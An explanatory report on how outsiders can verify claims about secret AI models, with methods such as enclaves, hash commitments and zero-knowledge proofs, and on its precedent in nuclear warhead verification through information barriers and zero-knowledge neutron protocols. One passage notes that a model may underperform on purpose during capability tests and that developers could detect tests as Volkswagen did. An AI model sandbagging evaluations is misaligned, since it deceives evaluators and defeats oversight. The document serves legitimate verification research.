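# Verifying properties of an AI model without revealing the model to the verifier

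## What has to be proved, and what has to stay secret?

The AI model behind a chatbot consists mostly of numbers called weights. A developer finds these numbers through training, which can cost tens of millions of dollars or more, and anyone who copies them has the model. Developers therefore keep the weights secret, along with much of the training data and many of the training methods. But outsiders have good reasons to want facts about the model. A regulator may want to know how it scores on a test of dangerous knowledge. A customer may want to know whether the model on sale is the one that passed the test, and a rival government may want to know how much computing was used to train it. Verifying a property without revealing the model means confirming the answer to such a question for someone who never sees the weights or the data.

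The prover is the party that holds the secret and makes a claim about it, and the verifier is the outsider who wants the claim confirmed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) takes both terms from computer security and applies them to possible treaties, where the prover may be a company or a state.

Such a check can stall even when nobody is dishonest. In a case described in *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), AVERI, a non-profit institute for AI auditing, wanted to test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a model whose weights belong to Google. The questions came from the reserve of AILuminate, a safety benchmark that the consortium MLCommons maintains. They tested whether a model would help with weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and violent crime, and no model had ever processed them. If AVERI had sent them through Google's ordinary interface,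 Google would have received them in plain text, and they might have ended up in the training data of a later model. A model that has already seen the questions can score well without having the ability or restraint that the test is supposed to measure. The paper cites a 2024 study that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in about half of 31 models.

Google could have protected AVERI's benchmark by giving AVERI the model's weights, but Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator who has received a leading model's unencrypted weights solely for that purpose. Instead, Google loaded the weights and AVERI loaded the benchmark into an enclave, a sealed and encrypted part of a chip. The paper reports that the run worked but gives no scores.

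### Two sets of secrets

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) defines this conflict. Let P_M be the information that the model's owner M wants to keep from the evaluator E, and R_E the information that E needs from M. There is a privacy problem if P_M ∩ R_E is not empty, that is, if E needs something that M wants to keep private. The problem is mutual if P_E ∩ R_M is not empty either, that is, if M also needs something that E wants to keep private.

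The first overlap is easy to see. Owners hide weights, architecture, training methods, datasets and the details of their safeguards. Evaluators would like to look inside the model, test a version without safeguards, and know exactly which version they are testing. The second overlap is less obvious, because a developer has no real need to read the test questions. But the developer does need assurance that the evaluator is staying within the agreed limits and isn't, for example, extracting the model piece by piece. The simplest way to get that assurance is to watch everything the evaluator does, which also reveals the questions.

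Evaluators may also want to hide their methods and scoring. Bucknall and colleagues draw a comparison with the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Software in the cars used steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure to recognise the official test, whose parameters were public, and switched the emission controls accordingly. An AI developer would find this easier, since developers usually know when a test is taking place and control the system throughout.

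However, after an early outside audit of one of its models, Anthropic concluded that it could have helped the auditors find more if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that developers could instead give evaluators more information about the model. They accept that evaluators would then sometimes rediscover what the developer already knew, but think the independence may be worth the extra effort.

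### What current access arrangements cost each side

Most outside evaluators reach a proprietary model through an API, which sends their questions to the developer's servers and returns the model's answers. The developer reveals very little, but the evaluator has to reveal the questions and trust the developer about which version is answering. To keep their fully private questions secret, the makers of the ARC-AGI reasoning benchmark tested OpenAI's o3 model only on a "semi-private" set.

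Contracts can partly protect an evaluator's questions. Some developers offer certain customers "zero data retention", a promise to keep no logs. Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an evaluator could verify that promise, and Trask and colleagues warn that questions can accidentally end up in later training data even under a careful agreement. Evaluators also have little power to insist on better terms where evaluation is voluntary, because a developer who dislikes the terms can refuse to take part.

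On-site access lets auditors see more of the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests showing some of the most sensitive material to a few members of an audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. The developer then has to trust people who will remember what they saw. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) contrasts inspectors with software, which both sides can read in advance and which can be written to retain only the result. On-site access does not make the evaluator's secrets any safer, because the tests still run on the developer's machines.

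*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) is the fullest public attempt to map these trade-offs. The study, from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, was supported by Google and drew on 39 experts and three workshops. It distinguishes three levels of access. Black-box access allows only questions and answers, grey-box access adds a partial view of the internals, and white-box access opens the weights, architecture and training data. The study rates each kind of access as low, medium or high risk in seven security categories. It rates permission to alter a model's internals as the most dangerous. Reading the internals carries a high risk of theft, and asking questions carries a medium risk because an adversary can train an imitation on the answers. The ratings are based on research, public incidents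 and expert opinion, and the study treats them as indicative.

Developers hesitate to share their models with outsiders because the weights can leak. In February 2023 Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full weights soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

The study's remedies mostly protect the developer. They include logging and reviewing evaluators' sessions and analyzing their query patterns. This monitoring is a sensible precaution against theft, but it can also expose a secret test. Hurel and colleagues found no shared international standard for third-party access as of May 2026, and developers and evaluators were still settling terms case by case.

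### Which claims have exact answers

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel et al., 2024) distinguishes verification from assessment. An assessor might ask an open question, such as what data a model was trained on, whereas a verifier has to confirm or refute a specific claim, such as that the model was trained on a particular dataset. Some of the claims that outsiders care about are much easier than others to state in a form that a verifier can confirm or refute.

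The simplest claim is one of identity, that this is the declared model. Comparing the two files of weights would settle it, but the outsider usually sees neither file. For example, *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) points out that someone who uses an openly published model through a hosting company cannot know whether the host is running that model, a modified version or a substitute.

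A claim that somebody ran a computation correctly is nearly as clear-cut. The weights, code and input should determine the output. In practice, honest re-runs of the same model can give slightly different results, so a checker who repeats the computation must decide how much difference to allow. Baker and colleagues list controlling this variation among the problems that verification has to solve.

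Whether a model scored above or below a threshold has a definite answer once the parties have fixed the test questions, the threshold and the marking rule. Marking can still require judgment, as in the Gemini test, where AVERI's staff evaluated the answers. Choosing the threshold also takes judgment. Baker and colleagues stress that even a perfectly verified score doesn't show whether the rule behind it addresses the danger people were worried about.

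Claims about training concern the past. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) lists what a developer could record: datasets and their versions, training scripts, software libraries, settings such as the batch size, the type of chip, and start and finish times. These items are well defined, but it is hard to prove that the record is complete. A developer may also train on undeclared data, and Reuel and colleagues report that a 2023 method for proving which data went into a model is not robust to small additions of harmful data. Baker and colleagues therefore aim to cover a rule about 90 per cent of a leading model's training data, but not necessarily a rule about all of it, because a developer could break a rule about all the data with very little computing. Completeness is also a problem for claims about the amount of computing used. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold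 of 10^26 operations. To check a claim against such a threshold, the verifier has to count the operations and also know that no chips were left out.

The claim that matters most for safety is the least exact. If a developer says that a model cannot help anyone build a biological weapon, a tester can show only that it failed to help in the tests they tried. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, explain that this is not proof because the tester may have lacked time or access, someone may later find a better way to draw out the ability, or the developer or the model itself may have underperformed on purpose. They think it may be impossible to rule out deliberate underperformance in sufficiently advanced systems. Claims about a model's goals are even harder to prove, since models may not have precisely defined goals. According to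 *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), it may be possible to verify that a developer trained a model to follow a particular written set of principles, but how to do so without exposing the training remains an open problem.

Even a flawless method of checking a model without revealing it would prove only that a particular model gave particular answers. Concluding from those answers that the model is safe requires a separate argument.

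### Commitments and proofs

Many of these checks need a commitment, which fixes a secret now so that it can be compared later. Commitments are usually made with a hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. For example, the standard hash function SHA-256 turns the character 2 into a string of 64 symbols beginning d4735e3a, and the character 1 into one beginning 6b86b273.

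Suppose a prover commits to the number 2 by publishing the first string. When the prover later reveals the 2, anyone can hash it and compare the result with the published string. A prover who tries to switch to 1 gets caught, because 1 hashes to a different string and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that hash to the same string. However, a verifier who suspects that the secret is a single digit can hash all ten digits and see which one matches. To prevent this, the prover attaches a long random string to the secret before hashing, and reveals both at the end. The commitment is then binding, meaning the prover cannot change the number, and hiding, meaning the verifier cannot work it out early.

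Developers can commit to a model's weights in the same way. Scher and Thiergart describe comparing the hash of the model under test with the hash of the model in use. They doubt that the comparison would be secure without trusted hardware. A dishonest prover could report the hash of one file while running another. A plain hash also can't show that two models are nearly the same. Developers often adjust a model slightly between the test and the launch, and even a small change makes the two hashes look unrelated.

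A prover may also want to show something about a committed secret without revealing it, for example that a committed model scores below 20 per cent on some test. Cryptographers judge procedures for doing this by three properties.

- **Completeness:** if the claim is true and both parties follow the rules, the verifier accepts it.
- **Soundness:** if the claim is false, the verifier almost never accepts it, whatever the prover tries.
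- **Zero knowledge:** the verifier learns that the score is below 20 per cent and nothing else, not even the score.

Soundness means that a false claim almost never passes, and the chance that one does can be calculated. If a cheating prover has a one-in-two chance of passing one round of checking, its chance of passing twenty independent rounds is 1/2^20, or about one in a million. Zero knowledge means that the verifier could have produced a convincing imitation of the whole exchange without the prover's help, so the exchange reveals nothing beyond the truth of the claim.

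A zero-knowledge proof protects the prover's secrets, but the definition does not require hiding the verifier's questions. Bucknall and colleagues observe that two proposals for zero-knowledge audits of AI models assume the model's owner can see the entire audit. Zero-knowledge proofs do exist for AI models, though they require a lot of computation. Unless they are combined with a way to conceal the test, they hide the model from the verifier but leave the test visible to the owner.

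### A company and its auditor, or two rival states

How strong a check must be depends on who might try to cheat it. Brundage and colleagues set out four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of leading AI companies, ranging from taking the company largely at its word to "treaty-grade" confirmation.

| Level | What the auditor works with | What can still escape notice | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
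| AAL-1 | A few weeks of queries, plus the company's own statements | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months of work with a partial view of the internals, documents and interviews | Undisclosed training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years with a full view of models, logs and training data | Compromised monitoring equipment or chips, collusion | Several million dollars a year |
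| AAL-4 | Continuous checks, including of hardware, and unannounced inspections | Entirely new evasion techniques, unknown flaws in cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues considered the first level achievable and the fourth infeasible for the time being.

An ordinary commercial audit is near the top of the table. If the company cheats, it will probably do so by cutting corners or picking its best results, and the company fears a careless auditor or a leak to a competitor. Both sides can rely on third parties. The enclave in the Gemini test protects its contents as long as the cloud provider and the chip's manufacturer do not conspire. Here the cloud provider was Google, which also owned the model, and Google's services signed and checked the report of what the enclave was running. Some of Google's code was also closed to inspection. AVERI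 knew this and accepted the arrangement, which seems reasonable for a first trial between organisations that were already working together.

A method that is adequate for an auditor can be useless for a treaty. It is hard to imagine China accepting the same terms from the United States, or the reverse. Baker and colleagues assume that a state may be determined to conceal a violation, and they count untrusted suppliers among the severe problems with relying on security features inside chips. The secrets also matter more, because states fear that a rival will find weaknesses in their military or industrial systems, and a verifier's test for knowledge of biological weapons may itself contain such knowledge. Harack judges that existing enclave technology is probably good enough for commercial models, but would not rely on it against a serious effort by a great power.

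Rival states faced this problem with nuclear warheads well before AI. Inspectors wanted to confirm that an object was a real warhead, but its owner could not let them see how it was built. Much of the work on that problem went into information barriers, equipment that measures a secret object and reveals only an agreed output, such as a green or red light.

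## How did inspectors check warheads without seeing their design?

Arms control treaties between the United States and Russia have counted warheads only indirectly. Inspectors count missiles, submarines and bombers, and the treaty assigns an agreed number of warheads to each. Inspectors under the 1991 START treaty and its successor, New START, carried radiation detectors. But Reinhardt, Hamel and colleagues point out in *Information Theoretic Metric of Verification System Performance* that inspectors used the detectors to confirm that certain objects were not nuclear, and that the rules did not provide for measuring actual warheads.

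A treaty that limited every warhead, including those in storage, would be harder to check. An inspector would have to confirm that a sealed container on its way to dismantlement holds a real warhead, since a state could otherwise hand over fakes and keep the weapons. From the late 1980s, laboratories in several countries designed equipment to check this. In their papers, the prover is the warhead's owner, called the "host", and the verifier is an outsider, called the "inspector" or "monitoring party".

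### What the radiation reveals

Plutonium and uranium are radioactive, and some of their radiation passes through a closed container. Each isotope, or variant of an element, emits gamma rays at characteristic energies, so a detector that counts gamma rays by energy records a spectrum with peaks at those energies. For example, uranium-235 has a peak at 186 kiloelectronvolts (keV), and uranium-238 has one at 1,001 keV. The peaks show which isotopes are present, and their relative heights help show the proportions. Weapon-grade plutonium contains little plutonium-240, and the usual test is whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is below 0.1. Plutonium also emits neutrons, and equipment that combines neutron counts with the gamma spectrum can estimate the plutonium's mass.

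The same measurements can also reveal information about a warhead's design. Surrounding material absorbs low-energy gamma rays more readily than high-energy ones, so the spectrum depends on both the plutonium and the material around it. *Physical Encryption of Sensitive Gamma-Ray Templates* (Hamel, 2019) therefore treats any stored gamma measurement of a warhead as sensitive. A leak could also help other countries build weapons. Mykkeltveit (2012) notes that giving inspectors unrestricted access to warheads would breach the Non-Proliferation Treaty and expose national secrets.

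Uranium is harder to recognise from outside, because other parts of the weapon easily absorb the low-energy gamma rays of uranium-235. Yan and Glaser's *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament*, a review of two decades of equipment, describes systems that send radiation into the object and record the response. One of them, from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, correctly distinguished 16 types of weapons and components in a blind test, but it had no means of hiding the measurements from an inspector.

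### Attributes and templates

In the attribute approach, the two sides agree on a list of properties and thresholds, and the equipment reports only whether the object meets them. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) chose this approach for the Trilateral Initiative (1996–2002), an effort to find a way to put plutonium from weapons under international inspection. *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue et al., 2001) lists the agreed attributes: the object had to contain plutonium, the isotope ratio had to be below 0.1, and the mass had to exceed a threshold.

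Attribute equipment doesn't need to store secrets between inspections, and the verifier can test it on unclassified plutonium. But an object can meet every threshold without being a warhead. A container with enough weapon-grade plutonium in some other form would pass all three Trilateral tests. This would matter more for a treaty that counts warheads than it did for the Trilateral Initiative, which focused on the material. Attribute checks also can't identify a particular type of weapon.

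Checking more attributes, such as symmetry, would exclude more impostors, but each one reveals another fact about the weapon, which the prover may not want to release. A threshold can also give away information. An American demonstration in 2000 set the minimum plutonium mass at 500 grams, which revealed nothing new because the United States had already made public that every pit (the plutonium component of a warhead) in its arsenal contains at least that much. *Trusted Radiation Attribute Demonstration System (TRADS) and Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS)* (Seager, 2007) also gives a technical reason for low thresholds. One portable American system could estimate only a minimum mass, so the threshold might have to be considerably lower than the true mass. In principle, a prover could then remove some of the plutonium and still pass.

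In the template approach, the equipment measures a reference warhead, stores the result, and compares it with measurements of later objects declared to be the same type. The two sides don't have to agree on what the warhead's mass or composition should be, and the comparison can use more detail than a short list of thresholds. Yan and Glaser report that experts generally consider templates harder to cheat. American technicians began using templates in 1994 to identify pits in closed containers at Pantex, the US plant that assembles and dismantles nuclear weapons.

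The main difficulty is making sure that the reference warhead is real, because identical fakes would match a fake reference. Yan and Glaser suggest that the verifier could choose the reference at random from warheads on deployed missiles, where a state presumably has little reason to keep fakes. The template also has to be protected for years, during which the prover must keep the verifier from reading it and the verifier must be sure that the prover hasn't replaced it.

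### Information barriers

Both approaches need an information barrier. Before engineers used that term, Cesar Sastre of Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York explained the idea with a deliberately unrealistic story. In *CIVET a Controlled Intrusiveness Verification Technology*, Sastre (1988) imagined that a state gives an impartial expert complete access to a vehicle that may contain forbidden warheads. The expert may send colleagues only a yes or no, and someone then reliably erases the expert's memory of the visit. In principle, both sides should be able to accept this. Sastre proposed replacing the expert with a machine that displays only what both sides have agreed to and retains nothing.

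AVNG, the design that came out of the Trilateral Initiative, is typical of later barriers. A gamma detector and a neutron counter feed two simple computers, and another unit combines their results and compares them with the thresholds. Only yes-or-no answers pass through a one-way link to the display. Shielded cabinets block radio signals, and the computers hold secret data only in memory that empties when the power goes off. If anyone opens the system during a secret measurement, a "security watchdog" cuts the power. Sastre had also wanted every measurement to take the same time, since the duration could give a clue about the data.

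A yes-or-no answer can still leak a secret, and Reinhardt and colleagues, at Sandia National Laboratories, have calculated how much. Let X be the fact the prover wants to protect and Y the answer on the display. A perfect barrier would satisfy

p(X | Y) = p(X),

so that seeing the answer would not change the verifier's beliefs about the secret at all. But this holds only if X and Y are statistically independent, and an answer about a warhead usually has some connection with the warhead's secrets. Reinhardt and colleagues therefore measure the leak in bits, using the mutual information

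I(X; Y) = Σ_y p(y) Σ_x p(x | y) log₂ [p(x | y) / p(x)].

The prover can't know what the verifier believed beforehand. They therefore take the largest leak over all possible prior beliefs.

The simulated example is unrelated to real warheads. A valid object contains caesium-137 and either cobalt-60 or yttrium-88, and the prover wants to hide which of those two it contains. That secret holds at most one bit of information. A barrier counts gamma rays in one band of energies and displays "valid" if the count falls within a set range. With a wide range, this barrier could leak nearly 0.8 bits, even though it displays only one word. With a narrow range, it leaked very little and still gave the verifier useful evidence of validity. A second barrier, which used a separate range around the expected count for each valid object, leaked a lot at every setting.

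### TRIS from detector to display

Sandia's Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS), which dates from 1999–2001, is one of the best-documented information barriers. *Trusted Radiation Identification System* (Seager, Mitchell et al., 2001) describes it step by step.

The detector is a sodium iodide crystal, two inches wide and two inches long, that gives off light when gamma rays strike it. A commercial analyser sorts the resulting electrical pulses by energy. The operator first covers the front of the detector with a tungsten shield and measures the background radiation. Thorium in welding rods inside the detector produces peaks at 239 and 2,614 keV, which the software uses to correct the energy scale. The operator then measures the object.

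Next, the software combines the counts into a few broad energy groups. Glaser, Barak and colleagues (2020) write in *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* that TRIS needs only 16 numbers to identify an object, while Seager and colleagues mention 17 channels. Seager's 2007 table lists 16 groups, one of which joins two separate energy ranges, and this probably explains the difference. The table marks two groups for exclusion, one because it is sensitive to errors in the energy scale and the other because it contains a peak that varies between samples of plutonium. The remaining groups have different allowances for normal variation, such as 1 per cent around the main uranium-235 peak and 20 per cent around the americium-241 peak, which also varies between plutonium samples.

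To make a template, TRIS subtracts the background and records a count and an uncertainty for each group. It then adds a digital signature, which it computes from the template and a secret number called a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the template hasn't changed since. The prover and the verifier each supply a random number, and TRIS generates the private key from both, so neither side can work it out alone. The private key disappears when the power goes off. The signed template stays on a small memory device that plugs into the classified half of the system.

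At a later inspection, TRIS checks the signature and compares the new measurement with the template. It uses a standard statistic called the reduced chi-square, which can be written as

χ²ᵣ = (1/ν) Σᵢ (Nᵢ − Tᵢ)² / σᵢ².

Nᵢ is the new count in group i after subtracting the background, and Tᵢ is the template's count. The variance σᵢ² covers random error and the allowance for normal variation, and ν is the number of independent comparisons. If two objects differ only as much as expected, the result should be around 1. TRIS accepts any result below 4.

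Real warhead templates are secret, but Glaser and colleagues have published a similar comparison for a solid 4.5-kilogram plutonium ball. Their system sorts 262,144 gamma-ray counts, collected in two to three minutes, into 12 groups. They use chi-square without dividing by ν and set a threshold of 30, which a genuine object should exceed about once in a thousand measurements. The ball passed all 100 repeated tests by a good margin. This shows that the measurement is consistent, but not how well it would reject a fake. Real warheads of the same type also differ slightly, so their results would vary more.

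None of the counts reach the TRIS display. The main unit contains two computers separated by a steel plate. The "red" computer handles the secret data, and the "black" computer runs the keypad and screen. They communicate by light through pinholes in the plate. Once the red computer begins to measure an object or read a secret template, they can exchange only whole numbers that stand for fixed messages. When the black computer receives a number, it displays the matching message. Before that cutoff, the two computers can also exchange a few other items, such as the public key.

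The verifier never sees any part of the template. Glaser and colleagues propose an alternative in which the prover stores the template on a punched card. At the first inspection, the reader displays a hash of the card, which commits the prover to its contents. At each later inspection, the verifier checks that the hash is the same. The two sides could also agree to cover the card with a mask that exposes only certain holes. The verifier could then confirm, for example, that the count in one group is below some limit.

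### Why the box has to satisfy both sides

Both sides have to trust an information barrier, because a single device handles the secret and produces the answer. The barrier therefore needs two kinds of checks. Equipment certification assures the prover that the device leaks no secrets, for example through a hidden transmitter or memory. Equipment authentication assures the verifier that its results are accurate and not subject to tampering, such as a hidden feature that makes the green light come on for a fake.

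*Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012), a paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, lists 14 design principles for these systems. It finds that most of them, including simplicity, full documentation and parts that inspectors can examine, help both the inspectors, who need to trust the measurements, and the host country, which needs to keep the warhead's design secret.

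TRIS also lets the verifier check for tampering. The verifier can type in a number, and each of the two computers combines it with its own software to produce a hash. Each hash must match the one from an identical machine whose software the verifier trusts. The verifier can also scan the welded steel case in about ten minutes. The random crystal patterns in the welds identify the case, and the scan can reveal holes that someone has drilled and repaired.

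The two needs conflict over access to the equipment. MacArthur and colleagues expect both sides to insist on the last private inspection of it before a measurement. The prover could use that inspection to rig the answer, and the verifier could use it to hide a transmitter. Seager and colleagues consider protecting secrets more important and conclude that the prover must supply the equipment. This leaves the verifier in a weaker position than under START, when inspectors brought their own detectors.

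Secrecy also removes much of the evidence that a verifier would normally use to check the equipment. Langner and colleagues report that two early American prototypes had intermittent faults that appeared only in secure mode, which hid all the diagnostic information, so engineers spent a lot of time looking for the causes. The equipment could show error codes to the prover alone, but the verifier would then need assurance that the prover wasn't tampering with the system while reading them.

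The barrier is also difficult to test properly. The verifier would want to insert an object that the prover can't identify, but the tests take place in the prover's building and require kilograms of plutonium. MacArthur and colleagues find it hard to imagine how to do this without the prover knowing which object is inside. A rigged system could then give correct results during tests and false ones during inspections, much as Volkswagen's cars ran cleaner in emissions tests than on the road. The AVNG design is meant to prevent this by separating the security switches from the measuring equipment. The equipment receives no signal about whether the object is secret, so it should work the same way for a test sample as for a weapon.

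Sastre had proposed settling the dispute over access by letting each side control the equipment at a different time. The prover would check it in private before the inspection, and the verifier would take it back to its own laboratory afterwards to look for tampering. Sastre reasoned that a leaked secret is lost at once and for good, whereas a verifier who discovers a false count a few days late has probably suffered little. But the prover would have to trust that the equipment retained no information when the verifier took it away.

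MacArthur and colleagues prefer random selection. The two sides design the system together, and the prover certifies several identical copies. The verifier then picks one copy for the inspection and at least one other to take home and examine however it likes. The copies taken home never measure a secret object. The prover doesn't know which copies the verifier will choose, so if it has rigged some of them, the verifier has a chance of finding one. This seems the better solution, but both sides have to guard the copies carefully, and MacArthur and colleagues admit that the practical details are poorly understood. They also assume that both states sincerely want the agreement to work.

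### What the laboratories built

Engineers did build and demonstrate such systems, and some of them measured real weapons or weapon components. The table gives the main examples.

| System | Date | Method | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIVET (US) | Early 1990s | Templates | Warheads and components in US exercises |
| TRIS (US) | 1999–2001 | Templates | Weapons and components at Pantex |
| Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration (US) | 2000 | Six attributes | Unclassified plutonium and a US weapon component |
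| Next Generation Attribute Measurement System (US) | 2005–2008 | Three attributes | Many plutonium samples |
| AVNG (Russia, with US support) | Demonstrated 2009 | Three attributes | Multi-kilogram plutonium samples |
| UK–Norway prototypes | From 2007 | Presence of plutonium and isotope ratio | Stand-in radioactive sources |

Brookhaven turned Sastre's idea into a working prototype, also called CIVET. Its custom circuit board has no operating system, and all its software and data are stored on four removable memory cards. The verifier supplies one of the cards, which holds data for checking the agreed program. The processor checks each instruction against this card and stops if it finds an error. *Building a dedicated information barrier system for warhead and sensitive item verification* reports that American teams used CIVET to verify warheads and components in several exercises.

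*Study of the CIVET Design of a Trusted Processor for Non-intrusive Measurements* (Vanier, Zuhoski and colleagues, 2001) reports that Russian weapons experts later examined the design and thought CIVET should protect secrets well. They were more doubtful about two other American prototypes, which used commercial analysers with many logic and memory chips that someone would have to check. They also warned that a cheat might swap the object or irradiate the detector from a hidden source, and suggested remedies including watching the object throughout and measuring the background radiation.

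The Trilateral Initiative's first prototype, which American engineers showed at Los Alamos in June 1999, was meant to start a discussion. One of its computers ran Windows and standard IAEA software, while another ran a minimal program. *Review of Prior U.S. Attribute Measurement Systems* (White, 2012) records that the United States never certified the prototype for secret objects and that nobody authenticated it. The prototype led to the specification for AVNG, but the initiative ended before Russian engineers had completed that system. They demonstrated it in June 2009 at Sarov, a Russian nuclear weapons centre, with a mass threshold of 2 kilograms. Russia certified AVNG for use there, and the design included many features to help with authentication.

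The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration came closest to a real inspection. In August 2000, a Russian delegation at Los Alamos watched an American system measure the pit of a US nuclear weapon. In about an hour, the system checked the three Trilateral attributes and three others: the plutonium's age, its symmetry, and the absence of plutonium oxide. According to *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration (FMTTD)*, the pit had the declared characteristics and the measurement released no classified information.

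The demonstration succeeded as a test of secrecy. The United States had certified the equipment for use on a secret object in front of foreign visitors, which Glaser and colleagues call the only precedent of its kind. The American team had also written documentation as though Russia were going to authenticate the system, but the visitors had no way to do so. They saw an American machine confirm an American declaration and had to trust that the machine wasn't rigged.

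A later American project, the Next Generation Attribute Measurement System, tried to gain trust by using commercial equipment. Its engineers reasoned that ordinary products have many users and that neither side is likely to have tampered with them. Buying parts anonymously and choosing among them at random could add assurance. But commercial products also do many things that a barrier doesn't need. The new system ran Windows XP and started from about 400 megabytes of software, whereas the software on each computer in the 2000 demonstration would roughly have fit on a floppy disk. White concludes that commercial equipment made the system easier to build but harder to authenticate.

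Yan and Glaser report that TRIS reliably recognised various types of weapons and components in tests at Pantex. *Next Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (NG-TRIS)* identifies two weaknesses in the original design. The analyser sat outside the protected case, and one internal chip held data that the software check couldn't cover.

The UK–Norway Initiative, which began in 2007, studied whether a country without nuclear weapons could take part in such an inspection. *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*, by Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo, describes it as the first such collaboration between a nuclear-armed state and one without nuclear weapons. The two countries jointly designed a portable information barrier, and each built a prototype. Hoibraten (2011) describes a gamma detector and a control unit that shows a green light if fissile material is present and a red light if not. A later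 version also checks the ratio of plutonium isotopes.

Britain could not share weapon secrets with Norway, so the partners used cobalt-60 in place of weapon material. According to a UK government account, this let them discuss every technical problem freely. In an exercise, they inspected a mock bomb called Odin, which contained radioactive cobalt and sodium. The project showed that the two countries could design and operate a barrier together, but not how well it would work on a weapon. At the time of Yan and Glaser's review, the researchers had tested the barrier only with stand-in sources.

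Despite these demonstrations, Glaser and colleagues wrote in 2020 that nobody had yet authenticated an information barrier. In *Developing an intrinsically secure information barrier for arms control verification through machine learning*, Padilla, Siefert and colleagues at Sandia still regarded this as the central difficulty. Hamel adds that any system that records a warhead's spectrum carries some risk of leaking it, even behind a barrier. Some physicists have therefore looked for ways to compare a warhead with a reference without recording the secret.

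## Can a warhead be compared with a reference without recording anything secret?

An information barrier records a warhead's secrets and must then keep them from the verifier. *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2012) proposes a measurement that would never record them. The verifier could read every detector and still learn only whether an object matches a reference warhead.

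Physics World's *Nuclear-inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles* explains the version that the three published in *Nature* in 2014. Alice has two cups with the same number of marbles, N, and wants to prove this to Bob without revealing N. She secretly puts 100 − N marbles into each of two buckets, then empties one cup into each. Bob counts the marbles in the buckets and finds 100 in both. He already knew he would find 100 if Alice was honest, so he learns nothing about N from the count. If the cups had held different numbers, at least one bucket would not have contained 100 marbles.

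### Filling the detectors in advance

In the warhead version, the marbles are neutrons and the buckets are detectors. A beam of neutrons passes through the object, which blocks more of them in some places than in others. Detectors behind the object would normally record this pattern, which is secret. The prover therefore exposes the detectors to neutrons in private before the inspection, giving the largest dose to those that will be behind the densest parts. The measurement then brings every detector up to the same total.

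The 2012 design relied on a hypothetical detector that returned to zero after reaching seven. A year later, in *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston switched to bubble detectors, which already existed. These are tubes of gel containing tiny droplets of superheated liquid. A fast neutron can turn a droplet into a visible bubble, and the two sides count the bubbles afterwards. The tubes contain no electronics for either side to tamper with.

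The prover chooses each preload so that

N_pre + N_exp = N_max.

N_exp is the number of bubbles a genuine warhead should produce at that position, N_pre is the secret preload, and N_max is the agreed total, which equals the count with no object in the beam. Glaser and colleagues set N_max at 1,000 in their simulation. Suppose a detector behind a dense part of the warhead should register 400 bubbles and one near the edge 800. The prover preloads them with about 600 and 200, so both end at about 1,000.

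The random noise must not reveal anything either. Neutrons arrive at random, so a count that averages N typically varies by about √N. If the prover could place exactly 600 bubbles in one detector and 200 in the other, only the neutron counts would vary, and the totals would vary by √400 = 20 and √800 ≈ 28. A verifier who saw enough repeated measurements could work out the secret counts from this scatter. The preload therefore needs the same kind of random noise as the neutron counts. The variances then add up to 600 + 400 in one detector and 200 + 800 in the other, so both totals vary by √1,000 ≈ 32, and neither the average nor the scatter depends on the warhead.

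Glaser and colleagues simulated a fake by replacing the tungsten with lead in a model of a British test object, a 19-centimetre ball of concentric shells that weapons laboratories use to calibrate imaging systems. The lead raised the neutron counts. If the detector in the example received 500 counts instead of 400, it would end at 1,100 instead of the agreed 1,000, a difference of about three times the usual scatter. A single reading like that could be chance, so the verifier looks at many detectors. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 5 per cent of genuine objects, 60 to 65 detectors were enough to catch the lead fake more than 99 per cent of the time. The verifier would retest any object that failed.

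The *Nature* simulations included a subtler change, the removal of 543 grams of tungsten, or 7 per cent of the total, from one part of the outer ring (Glaser and Goldston, 2015, *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*).

### Why the verifier chooses the detectors

A dishonest prover could preload detectors to suit a fake, so that the fake also brings them to 1,000. To prevent this, the prover must offer two sets of preloaded detectors, and the verifier chooses on the spot which set goes behind the reference warhead and which behind the object under inspection. If one set suits the reference warhead and the other suits the fake, there is a one-in-two chance that the verifier will swap them, making both totals wrong. If both sets suit the fake, the reference warhead will give the wrong total.

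Repeating the test with a fresh choice each time soon exposes a cheat, and Glaser and Goldston put the verifier's confidence at 95 per cent after five rounds. The 2013 paper suggests that the verifier might not need to measure the reference warhead at all, because the possibility of measuring it may be enough to deter cheating.

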